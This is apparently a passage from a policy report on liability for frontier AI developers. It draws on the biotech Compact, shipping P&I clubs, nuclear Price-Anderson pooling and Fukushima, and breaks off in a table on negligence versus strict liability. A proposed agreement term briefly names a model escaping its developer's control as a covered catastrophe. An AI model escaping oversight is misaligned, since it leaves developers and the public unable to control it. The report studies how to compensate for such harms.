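Genes from a modified maize could spread into a wild relative and halve its numbers in one valley. If the species recovers on its own, there is no claim. The mere presence of the new genes is not grounds for a claim either. A farmer who loses organic certification because of them cannot claim, since the agreement excludes personal injury, property damage and lost income. But if the wild relative cannot recover without help, restoring it would cost 20 million SDR, and the tribunal attributes 40% of the decline to a drought, the company owes 12 million SDR.

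The government must prove each part of its claim by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities that civil courts ordinarily use. Its evidence must rest on peer-reviewed, published and generally accepted methods. It must show that the organism can cause such a change, that the change would not have happened without the release, and that the genetic modification directly caused it. It must file within three years of when it should have known of the damage, and no later than 20 years after the organism's first approval or release in that country.

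The company can reduce its share by proving, to the same standard, a defence such as war, natural disaster or misuse by someone else. It can also argue that the damage matched a risk described in its own risk assessment, if the government had accepted that assessment and approved the organism.

A member pays at most 30 million SDR to repair the damage from one incident, or 15 million SDR if repair is impossible and the member pays compensation instead. All incidents involving the same organism share a total limit of 150 million SDR. If an incident affects several countries and one of them does not claim, that country's share of the damage comes off the limit for the others.

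There is no common fund. Members must show that they could pay, but their own balance sheets are enough. A company has to provide specific proof or security only after it has settled or lost a case. Faure and Jiang describe this as close to self-insurance, as did the industry itself in CropLife International's *Liability & Redress*. Its weakness is that the company may no longer have the money by the time a government wins, or other creditors may have a prior claim to it. Members do not pay for each other's damage, but they must take a defaulting member to court. If they fail to do so within 90 days, the government can bring that case itself.

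The Compact also promises money to outsiders, but many legal systems have been reluctant to let someone enforce a contract they did not sign. A government that files a claim therefore signs an arbitration agreement with the company. The company has ten days to sign it too, and if it refuses, the Compact's executive director signs on its behalf. A member cannot escape a pending claim by withdrawing from the Compact. Once the agreement is signed, an independent commissioner checks that the evidence is plausible, and the parties try to settle. If they fail, a tribunal under the Permanent Court of Arbitration decides the claim.

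No claim under the Compact is publicly known. Members must publish final awards and a yearly summary of concluded claims, but no summary appears to be public, so a claim that was settled quietly or dismissed could have gone unnoticed. An absence of claims would fit both the industry's view that its crops have never damaged biodiversity and the critics' view that almost nothing could meet the Compact's definition of damage.

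### The critics and the industry

Environmental groups disliked the idea from the start. A critical web page titled *Compact* records that they called it an "empty gesture" meant to undermine the treaty talks, and that many government delegates also had serious concerns. Lorch (2012) details the objections in *Biotech Companies COMPACTing their responsibilties*, quoting Duncan Currie, an environmental lawyer who thought the agreement "extremely unlikely to yield any actual compensation" outside extreme cases, because of the standard of proof, the need for a baseline and the list of defences.

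The defence for risks assessed in advance gives the company that holds the approval a reason to describe every risk it can think of, because that company also carries out the assessment. A government that accepts a thorough assessment may therefore weaken its own future claims. The defence applies only if the damage is of the type, size and likelihood that the assessment predicted, which means it applies when the assessment was good.

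The Compact defends its requirement of clear and convincing evidence by citing the *Trail Smelter* case, in which a tribunal applied the same standard and in 1941 held Canada responsible for fumes that crossed into the United States. But that case concerned smoke from one known chimney. A government trying to trace the decline of a wild plant to one company's gene has a much harder task, especially if nobody has monitored the plant's population.

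Some of the other criticisms do not match the agreement's text. When damage has a second cause, such as climate change, the tribunal must divide responsibility between the causes, as in the drought example, whereas Lorch claims that the agreement excludes any such damage. The agreement also leaves citizens' own claims alone and anticipates that a government which loses may sue elsewhere, although Lorch says that a government using the procedure gives up every other legal route for itself and its citizens. The agreement does restrict being paid twice. If a court later orders the company to pay for the same damage, the government may have to return what it received.

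Lim Tung (2013), in *Genetically modified organisms and transboundary damage*, objects that individuals cannot claim and that the agreement covers only its members' products. CropLife replied to the first objection that the state should protect biodiversity because it is a public good, and that national courts already deal with personal injury and property damage. In response to the second, the companies invited others to join. They had also hoped that insurers would sell cover for the promised payments, which would have made it easier for small firms and universities to prove they could pay. According to Lorch, no insurer had agreed to do so by 2012, and Faure and Jiang note that the agreement did nothing to solve this problem. The members they name are BASF, Bayer (which had bought Monsanto), Syngenta and Corteva (which came out of the merger of Dow and DuPont).

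It is harder to tell whether the offer weakened the treaty. Several developing countries wanted strict liability, and many governments and campaigners wanted compulsory insurance or a fund. Telesetsky (2011), in *The 2010 Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol*, describes how negotiators dropped both proposals, the second because the industry warned that it would raise prices. The treaty left these questions to national law. Telesetsky also reports an argument that governments could accept such a mild text because the companies had volunteered to be liable. But governments rejected the Compact as a replacement for the treaty, and countries that feared higher food prices might have resisted strict rules even without the companies' offer.

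### Why firms signed

In CropLife's 2008 document, the six companies were unusually frank about the bargain. Their representative told negotiators that directors could justify such a commitment only if they understood its value "in the context of these negotiations". In the same document, CropLife International asked governments for a treaty based on fault, with no fund and no compulsory financial security. But the companies' own agreement does not depend on fault, and it requires members to show that they can pay. The companies could be more generous in the contract because they had written its definition of damage and its limits themselves.

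The airlines faced a firmer threat when they signed, because the United States had set a date from which the treaty's cap would no longer limit their liability there. After the *Torrey Canyon* spill, tanker owners faced the prospect of differing national laws, some of which might have imposed unlimited liability. A common private limit gave insurers a definite figure to work with, and the industry could cite it when a legislature proposed a higher one.

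Pressure came from oil companies as well as governments. Oil companies owned many tankers and hired the rest from independent owners, and their hire contracts, called charters, commonly required the ship to be in TOVALOP. CRISTAL covered a cargo only if the tanker carrying it belonged to TOVALOP. An independent owner that stayed out would have lost customers, which is a large part of why nearly every tanker joined. Biotechnology companies faced no such pressure from buyers, and their agreement never spread far beyond its founders.

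The nearest equivalents to charterers in AI are cloud companies, which rent out the computers that run models, and large corporate or government customers. Either could refuse to deal with a developer that had not promised to compensate outsiders. Some cloud companies also develop frontier models, much as the oil companies owned tankers, so they would impose the same cost on themselves as on their rivals.

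### Terms for an agreement among AI developers

In CropLife International's announcement of the Compact's launch, the arbitrator Jan Paulsson predicted that it was "likely to generate emulation in other technologically advanced fields". Frontier AI developers have not copied it. A similar agreement between them would need at least the following terms. The figures are only illustrations.

1. The agreement takes effect once four of the six developers with the most capable models have signed, and it binds their subsidiaries. Other developers can join if they pass the same tests.
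2. Governments can claim emergency costs. People and companies can claim for death, injury and damage to property, and they can bring their claims together. Each developer makes a standing offer to arbitrate, which a victim accepts by filing a claim.
3. The agreement covers incidents that cause more than $100 million of damage through one of the events listed in California's statute on frontier AI, such as a model's escape from its developer's control.
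4. Liability is strict. A developer cannot defend itself by showing that it had disclosed the risk or that a regulator had approved the model.
5. The claimant has to prove on the balance of probabilities that the model contributed to the damage. The developer must preserve and hand over its records of how the model was used, and if they are missing the tribunal presumes that they would have helped the claimant.
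6. The limit is $10 billion an incident. The responsible developer pays the first $1 billion, and all the members, including that developer, share the rest in proportion to their revenue from AI.
7. Every member proves each year that it could pay its part. It can use its own assets only if it has a high credit rating, as under OPOL, and otherwise needs insurance or a bank guarantee.
8. Independent auditors check each member's safety practices. A member that fails pays a larger share of any loss, and the others can expel it.
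9. A member that leaves remains liable for ten years for the models it released while it belonged. The members cannot reduce cover for a model after releasing it.

The ninth term corrects a weakness in the Compact, which its members can amend by agreement among themselves. If they dissolve it, governments have 60 days to file final claims. Damage from a model might not appear until long after its release, so a promise that developers could cancel at short notice would offer little protection.

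The fifth would be hard to write for a crime. The Compact reduced a company's share where somebody else had misused its product. Under the same rule for AI, victims would recover little in many of the worst cases, because criminal misuse is one of the main dangers. Suppose an attacker plans a cyberattack with one company's model, writes the malicious code with another's and relies on an accomplice inside the target. A tribunal might assign 30% of the responsibility to the first developer. If the damage came to $5 billion, that developer would owe $1.5 billion, and the accomplice's share would almost certainly go unpaid. The clause could instead make any developer that contributed liable for the whole amount, as courts in many countries do with joint wrongdoers. This would protect victims better, but developers might owe billions for help that the criminal could easily have found elsewhere.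 A workable clause would probably impose full liability only where the model gave help that was not readily available without it, and the parties would dispute in every case whether that condition was met.

Sharing losses, as the sixth term requires, would be difficult for commercial reasons. A group might have four members that earn 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its revenue. If the smallest causes $6 billion of damage, it pays the first $1 billion and a tenth of the remaining $5 billion, or $1.5 billion in all. Its three competitors pay the other $4.5 billion. This would give them a strong reason to inspect its safety work, which is the main attraction of the arrangement, but an equally strong reason not to sign. Large oil companies avoided similar pools for offshore drilling because they did not want to guarantee smaller operators. The members would also need advice on competition law, since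 rivals that inspect one another and can expel a competitor may look like a cartel. The biotechnology companies attached an antitrust policy to their agreement even though they shared no losses.

Models with public weights may be the hardest to include. Their developer has no records of how people use them, so the presumption in the fifth term would count against it in every dispute. The developer also cannot withdraw a model after discovering a fault, and other members would be reluctant to share that risk. But excluding these models would leave the harm done with them outside the agreement and let a developer escape its obligations by publishing its weights. The members might admit such a developer only if it paid a higher share and put up security that stayed in place for years after each release. Companies that give their models away would find these terms expensive, and those with the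 least revenue would find it hardest to pay.

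## Pooled insurance in shipping and nuclear power

Shipowners and American reactor operators both help pay for their competitors' accidents. Shipowners share these costs through mutual insurers that they own and control, while federal law requires all reactor operators to contribute after a serious accident at any plant. Most proposals for compulsory AI insurance borrow from one or both of these systems. AI developers would probably resist paying for competitors' accidents more than any other term of an agreement.

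### How the clubs share a claim

In the nineteenth century, ordinary marine insurers covered only part of the cost of collisions and none of the claims for dead or injured passengers. Shipowners responded by insuring one another through protection and indemnity clubs, which date back to the 1850s (Bardot, 2011, *Overview of the Group and Club system*). Today the clubs cover claims by injured crew, cargo owners, port authorities and people whose coast a ship has polluted. Twelve clubs form the International Group, which insures about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to the American Club, one of its members.

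A club makes no profit. Its members pay a premium for the year, and the club can charge them more if claims are higher than expected, so a careless owner costs the others money. The preamble to the International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023) points out that an owner who pays too little also costs them money. The agreement therefore limits how far one club can undercut another to win a ship. The European Commission has investigated these limits on competition more than once, and closed its latest case in 2012 without finding a breach.

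The clubs also share large claims with one another and buy reinsurance together. The table shows how they would pay a $1 billion claim under the terms that the UK P&I Club (2025) gives for the 2026/27 policy year.

| Part of the claim | Who pays | Amount paid on a $1 billion claim |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club | $10 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | All twelve clubs, through the pool | $90 million |
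| $100 million to $750 million | First reinsurance layer | $650 million |
| $750 million to $1.5 billion | Second reinsurance layer | $250 million |
| $1.5 billion to $2.35 billion | Third reinsurance layer | Nothing |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurance for "overspill" claims | Nothing |

The clubs keep more of this risk than the table shows. They own a Bermuda reinsurer, Hydra, which bears $103.6 million of each year's losses in the first reinsurance layer before most of the outside reinsurers in that layer pay. If the $1 billion claim were the year's first large one, the clubs would together bear about $204 million and outside reinsurers would pay the other $796 million.

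If a claim exceeds all the reinsurance, the clubs share the excess and can charge their members for it. Marsh's *An eye on P&I* puts the theoretical maximum at $8.9 billion, based on the previous year's slightly lower reinsurance limits. Cover for oil pollution is limited to $1 billion.

The price of the reinsurance depends on the type of ship. In 2026/27 the owner of a container ship pays about $1.02 per gross ton, or about $102,000 a year for a 100,000-ton ship. This rate is 15% higher than the year before because container ships have recently caused large losses. The rate for dry cargo ships fell by 5% to about $0.58. The price of this catastrophe cover barely depends on how safe an individual ship is. The club's own premium does depend on each member's claims record, so owners still have a reason to avoid frequent accidents.

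Reinsurers are more cautious about events that could damage many ships at once. Above $750 million, they limit their payments for malicious cyberattacks to a total of $1.6 billion for the year, with a separate limit of the same size for pandemics. The clubs pool anything above those limits. Reinsurers also exclude some war risks in Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian waters, for which the clubs have bought back only $125 million of cover.

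### The Baltimore bridge

In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed and killed six construction workers. By September 2026 the clubs had set aside more than $2.8 billion for the claim, the largest in their history (Rosanes, 2026, *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*).

The programme in force at the time of the accident provided $2 billion of reinsurance above the first $100 million, and another $1 billion for overspill, according to West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2024/25*. A claim of $2.8 billion uses up the first $2.1 billion and $700 million of the overspill cover, which no earlier claim had reached. One reinsurer initially refused to pay $180 million, so the clubs, which have $6.8 billion in reserves, advanced the money until it agreed to pay. They did not have to charge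 their members. A broker at Gallagher Re, which earns money from arranging reinsurance, told Intelligent Insurer that the system had proved resilient (*The Dali claim showed just how resilient the re/insurance is*), and the evidence in this case supports that view.

Most of the money is for the state of Maryland. The ship's owner and manager had asked a court to limit their liability to about $44 million under an 1851 statute, but eventually agreed to pay the state $2.25 billion (WCBM, *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement*, 2026). In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the remaining claims for lost income, including those of dockworkers, exporters and manufacturers. He applied a 1927 rule that people cannot recover purely economic losses caused by damage to someone else's property (Simpson, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge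 Tragedy*, 2026).

Many American states have similar rules on land. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a payment network, thousands of shops might lose sales without any damage to their property. Even a pool with billions of dollars would owe them nothing if they had no claim in tort, and its members would have no financial reason to prevent those losses.

The insurance also did not prevent the accident. Investigators traced the first loss of power to a loose wire. In June 2026 the ship's chief engineer admitted a federal safety violation for hiding a hazard before the power loss, according to *Key Bridge collapse probe* (Soisson, 2026). A club's inspectors can miss hazards that the crew hides.

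### What an owner must do to stay insured

Clubs rely heavily on classification societies, private organisations such as Lloyd's Register and DNV that set technical standards for ships and check that each ship meets them. Their surveyors inspect each ship every year, and more thoroughly every five years. Under typical club rules, an owner must keep the ship in class with a society that the club accepts, report damage to the society, make the repairs it asks for and let the club see the society's records. The ship must also meet the safety rules of its flag state, the country where it is registered. The insurance normally ends if the ship loses its class.

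The clubs employ surveyors too. A club often inspects a ship before accepting it, especially if the ship is old, and can refuse to cover damage from a defect until the owner repairs it. This second inspection matters because the shipowner chooses and pays the classification society. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. The ship was classed by the Italian society RINA, which French courts later convicted of negligence in certifying it. An AI auditor that the developer chooses and pays would have the same conflict of interest. An insurer's own inspector would have less of one, provided the insurer stood to lose enough money.

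### How a certificate became a ticket of entry

Shipowners first joined clubs for their own protection. Governments later made insurance compulsory for tankers through the Civil Liability Convention, revised in 1992. The convention makes the registered owner liable for oil pollution without proof of fault, with a few exceptions such as war and sabotage. It also bars claims against the crew, the charterer and the salvor unless they acted recklessly or with intent. An owner whose ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil in bulk must have insurance or other security up to the convention's limit.

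For a tanker of 50,000 gross tons, that limit is about 32.9 million SDR, which is 4.51 million SDR for the first 5,000 tons plus 631 SDR for each additional ton. The limit stops rising at 89.77 million SDR. Companies that receive oil by sea pay for a separate international fund, which brings the total available in its member states to 203 million SDR. Shipowners and cargo interests share the cost, as they did under TOVALOP and CRISTAL.

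To get a certificate, the owner asks its club for a blue card, a document confirming the insurance. The flag state checks the blue card and issues the certificate, which the ship carries. After a spill, victims can sue the club directly. The club cannot use the owner's bankruptcy as a reason not to pay them, but it can refuse if the owner caused the spill deliberately.

The convention gets most of its force from a rule that each member state must require insurance for any tanker entering or leaving its ports, wherever the tanker is registered. An owner cannot avoid this requirement by registering the tanker in a country that has not joined, because the tanker still needs insurance to unload in a member state's ports. Later treaties imposed similar insurance requirements for ships' fuel and for removing wrecks. The European Union has gone further and requires most foreign ships of 300 gross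 tons or more to have liability insurance when they enter its ports.

The United States never joined the convention. In 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it passed its own law, which requires ships to prove that they can pay up to a federal limit and lets states impose unlimited liability. The clubs refused to provide the required guarantees because claimants could then have sued them directly in American courts, where the clubs would have had few defences. Shipping companies warned that oil imports might stop, but new specialist companies sold the guarantees before the December 1994 deadline, and tankers kept arriving. The insurance requirement therefore survived the established insurers' refusal. However, the new companies took on only a narrow guarantee, and most of the ships still had club insurance to pay actual claims.

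Some tankers that carry sanctioned oil now sail without reliable insurance, which leaves a serious gap in the system. The Maritime Executive's *Though Balance Sheets are Strong, P&I Clubs Face Risk From Major Casualties* lists this "shadow fleet" among the market's concerns.

### Price-Anderson, from the first dollar to the last

In the 1950s American insurers could offer only $60 million of liability cover for a reactor. Power companies and equipment suppliers told Congress they would probably stay out of the industry without a limit on their liability. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy the $60 million of insurance, committed the government to another $500 million, and capped total liability at $560 million.

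Under the Act, the operator's cover pays for an accident whoever caused it. If a supplier's faulty valve leads to a meltdown, the operator's cover extends to the supplier, even though the supplier may be legally at fault. Victims can take their claims to the operator without suing every company that worked on the plant, which makes this an American form of channelling. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must also give up most of its legal defences. A claimant then has to prove only that the radiation caused injury or damage and what that harm cost, according to a draft of the 2021 report to Congress by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American reactors.

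Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance, the most available on the market. The average premium is about $1.5 million a year per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A large reactor can sell hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity a year, so even a generous premium discount for safety would hardly affect its owner's profits.

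If damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all large reactors share the excess through retrospective premiums, which they pay only after an accident. The maximum is about $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme. An accident that did $4.3 billion of damage would leave $3.8 billion to share, or $40 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $400 million, even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant. The charge for the damaged reactor would also be $40 million.

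The law limits operators' payments to $24.7 million a reactor each year, so the $40 million would take two years to pay and the full $158 million would take seven. In its draft report, the commission concluded that smaller companies and companies with several reactors might be unable to pay if the yearly maximum rose above $50 million. Slower payments make it less likely that one accident will bankrupt other operators, but victims may have to wait.

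A surcharge of up to 5% can raise each reactor's contribution to $165.9 million. The total then reaches about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes no more than this. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but the law does not specify a source of funding.

The government promised far more at the start than it does now. Retrospective premiums began in 1975 at a maximum of $5 million a reactor, and every new reactor reduced the government's share. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the operators' $400 million and the $160 million of available private insurance added up to the original $560 million, which effectively ended the government's guarantee for large reactors. A government backstop can therefore be temporary, though this one took 25 years to phase out and depended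 on rapid growth in the number of reactors.

No American nuclear accident has required a retrospective premium. From 1957 to 2018, insurers paid about $522 million for 243 alleged incidents, including about $71 million for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Within days of that accident, insurance staff gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they had not spent.

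Past claims are little guide to the cost of a much worse accident. In 2021 the commission collected reactor operators' estimates of the off-site economic cost of their most extreme accident scenarios. The estimates ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion, so the current $16.3 billion would comfortably cover the lower ones but less than a third of the highest.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators pay for less insurance than the risk would require, and somebody else does bear any loss above $16.3 billion. But removing the cap might change operators' behaviour less than one would expect, because most of them would go bankrupt long before paying that much. The equal sharing of retrospective premiums may weaken the incentive to be careful more than the cap does, because a reckless operator and a careful one pay the same amount for off-site damage above $500 million.

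### The nuclear insurers and INPO

Reactors are hard to insure in the ordinary way because there are few of them, serious accidents are extremely rare, and a single accident could cost more than any insurer wants to risk. Insurers therefore formed national pools, in which each company takes a share of the risk from every reactor. The pool in the United States, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the $500 million policies, administers the retrospective premiums, and reinsures pools in other countries. Other property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so each insurer knows the most it could lose and won't also face claims on thousands of household and business policies.

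The operators own a separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to the plant itself and some of the cost of long shutdowns. They founded it in 1980 after learning from Three Mile Island how much an accident could cost a plant's owner. The clean-up took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers spent on claims and litigation. The commission now requires at least $1.06 billion of on-site insurance for each reactor site, and NEIL is the only company that sells it. NEIL made its largest payout, $835 million, after workers cracked the concrete containment building at Florida's Crystal River plant during a repair in 2009, rather than after a radiation accident.

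NEIL thus has more at stake in everyday reliability than the liability pool does. It inspects plants for hazards such as fire and also uses information from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up nine months after Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experts, including staff from other operators, to examine each plant about every two years. The team gives the plant a confidential rating, which INPO shares with the chief executives of other companies. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

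INPO can draw on the experience of the whole industry, and staff may speak more openly to its experts than to a regulator that can fine their employer. But the public does not see its ratings, and INPO has no power to close a plant.

### A patchwork of nuclear conventions

Other governments copied much of the American law into treaties. Western European countries adopted the Paris Convention in 1960, and a wider group adopted the Vienna Convention in 1963. Both make the operator liable without proof of fault, require it to have insurance or other security, and normally send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. They also generally prevent victims from suing anyone else. This is stricter than the American law, which allows suppliers to be held liable but covers what they owe.

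The two conventions initially did not cover victims in each other's member states. The Soviet Union had joined neither when its Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to other countries. Governments such as West Germany's compensated their own farmers for contaminated crops and milk.

A 1988 protocol connects the two conventions, but only for states that have joined it. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which took effect in 2015, was supposed to create a global system that countries outside both older conventions could also join. The United States, Japan and India have joined it, but China has not joined any of the three.

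Countries that belong to a nuclear liability convention can have very different levels of protection. The revised Paris Convention makes operators liable for at least €700 million, while the original Vienna Convention let states set a limit as low as $5 million at the 1963 gold price. The supplementary convention adds a common fund, but for an accident in the United States it would currently provide at most about $57 million, less than 0.4% of the American industry's own cover. American suppliers are supposed to pay the country's contributions to the fund. In early 2025, ten years after the convention took effect, the Department of Energy was still working on a formula for dividing the cost among them.

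India's experience shows how strongly suppliers care about channelling. Its 2010 liability law allowed an operator to recover money from the supplier of defective equipment. American companies stayed away despite a civil nuclear trade agreement between the two governments, and India repealed the law in 2025. AI chipmakers and cloud companies might react the same way to a rule that let a developer pass its liability on to them. Channelling would satisfy them, but it would also give them one less reason to refuse business from a careless developer.

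### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japanese law made the operator, TEPCO, liable without proof of fault and without a cap, but required financial security of only 120 billion yen for the site, about $1.5 billion at the time. Damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, about 60 times the required security, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft gives a broader total of more than $200 billion, which appears to include the clean-up.

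Private insurers did not pay the 120 billion yen, because their liability policy excluded earthquakes and tsunamis. The government had agreed to cover those risks and paid instead. TEPCO could not afford the rest. In 2011 the government created a new body to finance the compensation and required other nuclear operators to help fund it. In 2012 the government took control of TEPCO. Victims received large payments because the state kept the company in business. Electricity customers and taxpayers bore much of the cost.

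Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO prepare for the tsunami. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the site, far higher than the company had prepared for. Managers asked for more research instead of building a higher wall. Insurers had little reason to press the company, because they would not have to pay if the sea flooded the plant. An AI insurer that excluded catastrophic misuse would also have little reason to check a developer's safeguards against biological weapons, even if it carefully inspected the developer's data protection.

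American law would have made more money available. If each of the three meltdowns counted as a separate incident in the second layer, the industry would have owed up to $47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is still roughly half the lower estimate of the damage, and the yearly limits would have delayed much of the payment.

### Did pooling make ships and reactors safer?

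Operators that pay for each other's accidents have a reason to inspect one another. Nuclear operators may have an even stronger reason. After another accident like Three Mile Island, the public might demand the closure of every reactor, so one company's carelessness could shut down its competitors' reactors too.

American reactors became more reliable after 1979. They produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from several a year to fewer than one. It is hard to say how much INPO and NEIL contributed, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules at the same time, stationed more permanent inspectors at plants and required better training. Starting in the late 1990s, many owners also sold electricity in competitive markets, where they lost money whenever a reactor stopped.

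The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is better evidence of the relative power of INPO, the regulator and the plant's owner. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, with little result. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and other nuclear companies added to the pressure. The company's two top executives left in early 1988. The industry's own inspectors helped to remove the managers responsible, but only after the regulator had closed the plant.

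Public and private inspectors can also miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water inside. The leak had gone on for years, but INPO's teams and the commission's inspectors had both missed it. The commission had also let the owner postpone the inspection that eventually revealed it.

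Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to fewer than two a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, although the world now ships more oil. Insurance alone cannot explain the improvement, because the clubs already insured most tankers in the 1970s. Since then, governments have required double hulls and safety management systems, and port inspectors have detained unsafe ships. Higher liability may have made shipowners and clubs more willing to support these changes, and the clubs helped to enforce them by requiring ships to meet classification societies' standards and comply with the law.

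Almost no large group of comparable ships or reactors operated without pooling, so this history cannot show its net regulatory effect. The history suggests, however, that inspections by insurers and competitors work best when a public authority can stop the ship or close the reactor. Without such an authority, a pool of AI developers would be in the position INPO was in before the Peach Bottom shutdown, when it could criticize a plant but not force it to change.

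### Where AI differs

A pool needs enough members that each can afford its share of a large loss. Operators of the 95 American reactors can raise $15 billion because they owe up to $158 million per reactor before the surcharge. Six frontier developers would have to promise $2.5 billion each to raise the same amount. If the accident bankrupted the developer responsible, the other five would have to pay $3 billion each, or the victims would receive less. Adding companies that build products on frontier models would not spread the risk much, because many of them would depend on the same few models.

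The clubs also have extensive data on accidents at sea. The International Group of P&I Clubs reports 1,046 incidents between 1999 and 2019 in which a ship had a local pilot on board and the liabilities exceeded $100,000. That is about one a week for a single kind of accident, enough to show which ships and manoeuvres are dangerous. Nuclear insurers have much less claims data, but they can use engineering models that estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, many of which operators have measured for decades. AI insurers have neither a long record of large claims nor a reliable way to calculate the chance of a catastrophe from the parts of a model. Developers' reports of near misses could help, but only if competitors agreed to share them.

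Shipping losses are easier to pool than AI losses because they are more confined geographically. When the *Dali* destroyed a bridge, the clubs could draw on premiums from ships all over the world. Radiation can cross borders, but it comes from a known site, so the nuclear conventions can usually choose the court in advance. A flaw in a widely used AI model exists wherever people run the model. Criminals could exploit it in several countries on the same day, and an insurer that covered developers, hospitals and banks might have to pay all of them at once. The reinsurers' annual limit on cover for cyberattacks against ships reflects the same concern about simultaneous claims.

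Ships and reactors also change slowly. A ship may sail for 25 years, and American reactors receive 40-year licences, which the commission can extend to 60 or 80 years, so surveyors who learn a design's weaknesses can use that knowledge for decades. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, may release several models between two of INPO's visits, and the newest can have dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked. An AI insurer would therefore have to reassess the risk before each major release and would need the right to change the terms or suspend cover during the policy year.

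## How liability rules change what a developer spends on safety

A judgment-proof developer may spend too little on preventing a catastrophe even if the law makes it strictly liable and every victim wins in court. Economists use a simple model to work out how large the shortfall is and what would reduce it.

### The standard model of care

Suppose a developer spends *x* a year on safety, and *p(x)* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that does *H* of damage. The chance falls as the developer spends more. Society bears the cost of the safety work plus the expected damage:

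*x* + *p(x)H*

The best amount of safety spending makes this total as small as possible. Beyond it, another dollar of spending prevents less than a dollar of expected damage. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would face the same total and would choose the same amount. But if the most it can lose is *W*, and *W* is less than *H*, it will minimise a smaller total:

*x* + *p(x)W*

Suppose a catastrophe would cause five times as much damage as the developer can lose. The developer stops spending on safety when the last dollar it spends reduces its own expected loss by one dollar, though that dollar also reduces the total expected damage by five dollars.

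Suppose a developer could spend $3 billion a year on stronger containment and monitoring, which would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1% to 0.2%. Expected annual damage would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion, so society would gain $8 billion for $3 billion. A developer with $200 billion to lose would reduce its own expected loss by only $1.6 billion, from $2 billion to $400 million, so it would not spend the $3 billion. It would recover the cost only if it had at least $375 billion at stake, because reducing the chance of that loss by 0.8 percentage points is worth $3 billion.

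That figure assumes that victims always win and collect. If the developer thinks victims have a 50% chance of doing both, the break-even stake doubles to $750 billion.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI and tort law, points out in the magazine Noema that once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, further harm doesn't affect its finances. If a $300 billion accident would bankrupt a developer, the developer has no more financial reason to prevent an equally likely $3 trillion one.

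### What a trillion-dollar valuation changes

Some frontier developers, or the companies that own them, are now worth more than $1 trillion. A company worth that much would gain the full $8 billion from the safety programme, so it would pay for the programme. For accidents of up to about $1 trillion, these companies are much less judgment-proof than a start-up with a similar model.

Victims could collect far less than the company's full valuation, though, because most of it reflects expected future profits, which might vanish after a catastrophe. A company once worth $1.5 trillion might have only $100 billion left to pay claims. This shortfall affects compensation more than incentives, because shareholders would lose everything either way. But they would lose much of their investment even if nobody sued, since customers would leave and governments might shut the company down. A developer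 that expected to lose $400 billion even without lawsuits would already have enough reason to run the $3 billion programme.

Even a highly valued company would spend too little on preventing the largest disasters, because it can lose no more than it is worth. If the possible loss were $16 trillion, roughly the estimated cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States, the same reduction in risk would be worth $128 billion a year to society, but a company worth $1.5 trillion would pay at most $12 billion a year for it. A company can also reduce what it stands to lose by putting a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets, because courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

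Competition creates a different problem, which greater wealth does not solve. Suppose the safety programme delays a release and $9 billion of profit goes to a rival, raising the programme's cost to the developer to $12 billion. The cost to society is still only $3 billion, because the rival's owners gain what the developer's owners lose. Even a developer liable for the whole $1 trillion catastrophe would reduce its expected liability by only $8 billion, so it would decline the programme. If the rival faced the same liability, it would have more reason to wait too, and the delay would cost the developer less. This is one reason for liability rules to cover developers in several countries.

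### Negligence or strict liability

Negligence law can sometimes make a judgment-proof company more careful than strict liability would. Suppose courts regard the $3 billion programme as reasonable care. A developer that runs it then owes nothing, even if the catastrophe happens. The programme therefore removes the developer's 1% chance of ruin by lawsuit, and the break-even stake falls from $375 billion under strict liability to $300 billion. A developer with $350 billion to lose would run the programme under negligence but not under strict liability.

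This is one of Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan's main arguments for negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, whose model could do $200 billion of damage, choosing between three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's cost plus expected payment under strict liability | Society's cost plus expected damage |
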